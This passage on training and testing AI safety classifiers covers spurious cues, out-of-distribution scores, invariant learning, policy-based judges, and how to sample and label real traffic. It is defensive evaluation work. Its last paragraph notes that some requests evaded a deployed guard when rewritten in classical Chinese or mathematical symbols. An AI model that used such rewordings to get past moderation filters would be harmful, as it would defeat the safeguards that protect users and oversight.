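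Many developers also generate matched pairs of harmful and harmless examples, but what a model learns from them depends on how the examples differ. The Qwen Team paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake". This teaches a model that "make" is harmless, but it could also teach the model to flag any text containing "bomb". *HaloGuard 1.0* keeps the topic and vocabulary the same and changes the intent, for instance by pairing a request for help committing arson with a question about investigating fires. This makes keywords less useful for telling the two examples apart.

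A classifier can learn the wrong cue even from a large, varied training set. Lenin and colleagues built a guard model that scores a reply word by word as a chatbot writes it. To test whether the model was using the reply, they paired safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt. A model that judged only the prompt would give both replies the same label and get every pair wrong. Their first version got only 13.9% of the pairs right. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first word, so the prompt alone was nearly always enough to predict the label. Liu and colleagues had found a similar reliance on the prompt in Llama Guard 3 when they tested it with blank replies.

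Lenin and colleagues then trained the model on another 106,043 replies and averaged the weights of the old and new versions. About half of the unsafe replies in the new data began harmlessly. The average F1 on six public benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38%. More examples of the original kind would probably not have helped, because they would have contained the same giveaway.

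### How guard models do outside their training data

WildGuard's own test set has human labels, but its texts come from the same synthetic process as the training data. The Qwen Team measured an F1 of 88.9 for WildGuard on requests from that set, compared with 70.8 on ToxicChat. Different labelling rules may explain some of this gap.

PolyGuard's developers tested the value of real conversations more directly. They trained a Qwen2.5 version and a Ministral version, each on translated data alone, real conversations alone, and both together. Each cell gives the Qwen2.5 version's score, then the Ministral version's.

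| Training data | Test made from WildGuard's data (F1) | Outside multilingual tests (F1) | Outside sets of unsafe text (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 85.0 / 84.3 | 74.6 / 73.9 | 79.8 / 77.1 |
| Real conversations only | 64.7 / 63.1 | 74.6 / 75.4 | 82.3 / 85.8 |
| Both | 83.8 / 83.4 | 74.9 / 73.9 | 81.3 / 77.3 |

Kumar, Jain and colleagues conclude that combining translations with real conversations is the most robust option. This holds for all three tests taken together, but adding real conversations to the translations raised the outside scores by at most 1.5 points. Real conversations alone did about as well as the combination on the outside multilingual tests and better on the sets of unsafe text, with less than a quarter of the data. The scores in the last column need caution because those sets contain no harmless text. Each figure comes from a single training run.

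Training on translated data seems to help classifiers a great deal in languages other than English. On RTP-LX, a set of prompts in dozens of languages, the Qwen Team found that WildGuard's F1 was 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. PolyGuard, which was trained partly on Arabic translations of WildGuard's data, scored 91.2 in English and 84.9 in Arabic. The two classifiers are built on different language models, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap in Arabic.

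A classifier may also score well on a public benchmark partly because its training data included the same or similar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that every guard model tested scored at least 6.5 percentage points lower on 145 newly written prompts than on 1,300 public ones. The new prompts were also subtler, so part of the drop may be due to their difficulty.

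### Learning cues that hold across sources

Developers may have no labelled text from the setting where they will use a classifier. In *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried to make a classifier trained on comments work on machine text without such labels. In their example, abusive posts on a forum contain more grammatical mistakes than civil ones. A classifier trained on those posts may treat mistakes as a sign of abuse and then miss a chatbot's abusive replies because their grammar is perfect.

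Their approach, invariant learning, compares several sources of text, called environments, and favours cues that predict harm equally well in all of them. One version, called V-REx, adds a penalty to the training loss when the classifier does better on some sources than on others:

minimise Σ Rₑ + β × Var(Rₑ)

Rₑ is the average loss on source e, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose classifier A has losses of 0.20 and 0.60 on two sources, while classifier B has a loss of 0.42 on both. Ordinary training selects A, because its total loss is 0.80 and B's is 0.84. But A's losses have a variance of 0.04, so with β = 10 the penalty raises its total to 1.20, while B's stays at 0.84. A may have relied on a cue that works well on one source and badly on the other.

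Someone first has to divide the text into suitable sources. Zheng and colleagues divided Civil Comments by date and by the number of identity groups mentioned. They also tried a method that destroys the meaning of each comment, for example by shuffling its words or keeping only its metadata, and trains a model on what remains. That model can use only misleading cues, and the method groups comments for which it makes similar predictions.

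In an artificial test, GPT-3 added grammatical mistakes to the toxic comments in the training data but to the harmless comments in the test data. Accuracy rose from 6% with ordinary training to 16% with the strongest penalty, still far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

They also tested the classifiers on two sets of GPT-3 text that people had labelled. One set continued sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, and the other came from prompts asking for a controversial or hateful statement by someone in a named profession. When the researchers chose β using only the comments, no version of the method clearly beat ordinary training. When they chose it using labelled samples of GPT-3's text, one version improved results on the second set, where loss fell from 1.02 to 0.69 and calibration error from 32% to 21%. That classifier became less confident in its mistakes but not clearly better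 at finding toxic text, since its F1 rose only from 0.14 to 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.11 across five runs.

Zheng and colleagues also compared Perspective's labels with people's. Cohen's kappa was 0.36 on the continued sentences and 0.15 on the statements. They suggest that agreement was higher on the continued sentences because these were more like the forum text that Perspective was built for.

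Invariant learning can't remove a misleading cue that all the sources share. If commenters used "gay" as an insult in every year of the data, dividing the comments by year won't teach a classifier to ignore the word. The method also assumes that a given text is equally harmful everywhere, so it can't adapt a classifier to a new definition of harm. And a developer who has labelled samples for choosing β could train on them instead.

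*UniGuard*, a newer guard model, uses contrastive learning, which shapes a model's internal representations by comparing examples, to build a shared representation for different kinds of input, including agents' transcripts. Removing contrastive learning and calibration training together lowered average F1 by 13 points, so the test doesn't show how much the shared representation contributed.

### Putting the policy in the prompt

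When the definition of harm changes, a developer can put the new definition in a written policy for the classifier to read. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy along with each text and works through the policy before giving a verdict. *CourtGuard* (2026) includes a policy written for gpt-oss-safeguard, which lists violating content (label 1) and allowed content (label 0) for each category. Its rule on financial advice prohibits recommending a particular investment as a certainty but allows general information with a clear warning about uncertainty. A developer who finds this rule too lenient can edit it without retraining the model.

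Models can now apply unfamiliar policies quite well. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports an F1 of 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on a test of adapting to new policies, and 91.3% for Shieldstral, which is about a seventh of the size. Shieldstral answers with a single token, while the larger model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

But a policy doesn't give a model the knowledge to recognise what the policy describes. ShieldGemma barely got better at telling reclaimed slurs from hateful ones when its policy explained the difference. When Chu and colleagues tested models on Taiwanese texts, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 7% of the harmless ones, the highest rate of any model. They gave it Llama Guard's policy to make the comparison fair, so it might have done better with a policy written for Taiwan.

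Editing a policy after looking at the test results has the same effect as choosing a threshold on the test data. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which concerns leaks of confidential data through coding agents, avoids this by freezing the policy before testing. It then tests gpt-oss-safeguard and three general-purpose models with the same policy file and the same 927 prompts. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that researchers who use a language model as a judge publish its instructions and settings, because others can't repeat the measurement without them.

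### Using a general-purpose judge

In their 2026 replication of HateBench, Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a cheap general-purpose model, label the original samples and compared its answers with the human labels. Its F1 for hateful text was 0.865, with a precision of 0.817 and a recall of 0.918. TweetHate, a much smaller classifier trained on comments, scored 0.848 on the same measure in the original study.

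GPT-5-mini missed less hate than TweetHate but had more false positives. It labeled 748 harmless samples as hateful, or about 18%, compared with about 8% for TweetHate. As with Perspective, its false positive rate is probably lower on text with less swearing than HateBench's.

Its F1 score also varied by group. It was 0.754 for texts about Asian people, 0.761 for Black people and 0.771 for non-binary people, but 0.959 for Christians and 0.955 for Mormons. Some of this gap may come from the data, since religious groups were more often the target of hate in the samples and a larger share of hateful text raises F1. GPT-5-mini's labels also differed from people's labels on 29% of OPT's samples but only 6% of GPT-3.5's. Such uneven errors can make one chatbot look more hateful than another when both are equally hateful.

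Using a language model as a judge costs little in research. Becker and colleagues budgeted $15 for OpenAI's models to generate some of the text and label more than 24,000 samples, which is at most about 0.06 cents per label. At that price, labelling the 500 million requests a day that Perspective handled at its peak would cost about $300,000 a day, so a large platform might use a judge only for texts that get uncertain scores from a cheaper classifier.

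A judge may also share the errors of related models, as omni-moderation's first place on GPT-5-mini's labels suggested. To guard against this, the Qwen Team used two other models to grade a chatbot they had trained to reply more safely using Qwen3Guard's verdicts. WildGuard rated 98.1% of the chatbot's replies safe, while the general-purpose model Qwen3-235B rated 86.5% safe. The two must have disagreed on at least 11.6% of the replies, so without human labels neither figure reliably measures the chatbot's safety. Qwen3-235B also wasn't fully independent, because an earlier version of it had helped label Qwen3Guard's training data.

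### Testing on the real stream

Developers should test each of these remedies on the text that the classifier will judge. They should draw a random sample before any filter removes text, because the text that gets through contains none of the classifier's false alarms. Sampling many users is better than sampling many texts from a few, since one person's requests tend to be similar. For agents, the natural unit to sample is a complete run.

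People then label the sample without seeing the classifier's scores. They need a written definition of harm and any context the decision depends on, such as the request a reply answers. At least two people should label each text independently, and if the text contains slurs or dialect, some of them should know the community involved.

When harm is rare, even small labelling errors can badly distort a classifier's measured recall. Suppose a sample of 19,600 texts contains 196 harmful ones, and the labellers find all of these but also mark 1% of the harmless texts, or 194, as harmful. A classifier that catches 85% of the truly harmful texts and correctly passes nearly all the others would then appear to have a recall of about 43%. Rechecking the 390 texts marked harmful would fix most of this with little extra work.

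Rao and colleagues similarly rechecked the items in WildGuard's test set on which GPT-4 disagreed with the human label. This is efficient, but it misses any mistake that GPT-4 and the labellers both made.

The developer should report errors separately for requests, replies, tool calls and whole runs, and then for each language, dialect and identity group that matters to the service. A single average would hide the kinds of failure seen in earlier tests. Real runs in which an agent does harm may be too rare to sample. Planted faults like those in TraceSafe can help, but they measure recall only for faults that someone thought to plant.

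### How many texts to label

The sample size depends mainly on recall, because only harmful texts provide information about it. To estimate a recall of about p to within d, with 95% confidence, the developer needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

harmful texts. For a recall near 85% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.0025, or about 196. If 1% of the stream is harmful, finding 196 harmful texts takes a random sample of about 19,600.

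| Margin around a recall of 85% | Harmful texts needed | Random texts, 10% harmful | Random texts, 1% harmful | Random texts, 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 49 | 490 | 4,900 | 49,000 |
| 5 points | 196 | 1,960 | 19,600 | 196,000 |
| 3 points | 545 | 5,450 | 54,500 | 545,000 |

If two people each spend half a minute on every text, 19,600 texts take about 330 hours of work. Measuring ten groups with the same precision requires 196 harmful texts about each group. The false positive rate is much easier to measure because nearly all the texts are harmless. With 19,400 harmless texts, the margin of error around a false positive rate of 1% is about 0.14 percentage points.

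### Sampling by score

Developers can save labour by reading a larger share of the texts that are likely to be harmful. They divide the stream into bands by classifier score and take a random sample from each band. In this invented example, the stream has 100,000 texts and the classifier flags the top band.

| Score band | Texts in the stream | Texts labelled | Harmful texts found | Estimated harmful texts |
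|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 800 |
| Middle | 5,000 | 2,500 | 75 | 150 |
| Low | 93,000 | 6,200 | 3 | 45 |
| Total | 100,000 | 9,700 | 478 | 995 |

The labelled sample no longer resembles the stream, so each text has to count for as many texts as it represents. If band b has N texts, of which people label n and find h harmful, then

estimated harmful texts = Σ N_b × h_b / n_b

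Each labelled text in the top two bands stands for two texts, and each one in the low band stands for 15. With these weights, the estimated recall is 800 / 995, or 80%. Without them, it would be 400 / 478, or 84%. Omitting the weights distorts the false positive rate more, giving 600 false alarms among 9,222 harmless texts, or 6.5%, instead of the weighted estimate of 1,200 among 99,005, or 1.2%.

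The recall estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points, and a simple random sample would need around 24,000 texts to match it. Sampling by score band therefore saves more than half of the labelling here, though it saves less if the score predicts harm poorly. The estimate for the low band is also uncertain because it depends on only three harmful texts. The band could plausibly contain anywhere from about 9 to 131 harmful texts, and at the upper end recall would be only 74%.

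Skipping the low-scoring band is risky. Chu and colleagues had 21,012 distinct requests from a Taiwanese chatbot. They used scores from Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint to pick 930 for people to label, and 48 of these were harmful. If 0.5% of the 20,082 unread requests were also harmful, the selection would have missed about 100, twice as many as it found. Training and testing a classifier on only the labeled requests would leave these out. Reading a few thousand of the low-scoring requests would have given an upper limit on the number missed.

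The developer can also form the bands with a second classifier, which can often find texts that the classifier under test misses. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains separate models to predict when a guard model's verdict is wrong. On datasets they weren't trained on, the most consistent of these models identified correct and incorrect verdicts 10 to 26 percentage points more accurately than assuming that the guard was always right. The models helped less when the guard was already accurate. However the developer forms the bands, the same weights correct for it, as long as every text has some chance of selection.

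### Setting the threshold and testing again

The developer should set the threshold on one part of the labelled data and measure errors on the rest, keeping all of each user's texts in the same part. Skipping this split does more harm when there is more to tune. Lenin and colleagues got an average F1 of 83.3 when they chose their decision rule on half of the benchmark data and tested it on the other half, and 83.6 when they used all the data for both. A developer who tries dozens of policies, thresholds and models on a few hundred harmful texts could easily see a larger difference.

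A test result applies only to the version of the classifier, the instructions and the stream of text that were tested. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, deployed a guard model on 30 March 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes six kinds of threat that got past it between April and June, including requests rewritten in classical Chinese or mathematical symbols and requests for help with gambling. Sangfor found them by monitoring the traffic behind the guard and trained a new version of the guard for each one. Monitoring finds only the misses it can detect, so people still have to read a random sample of the texts that raised no alarm.
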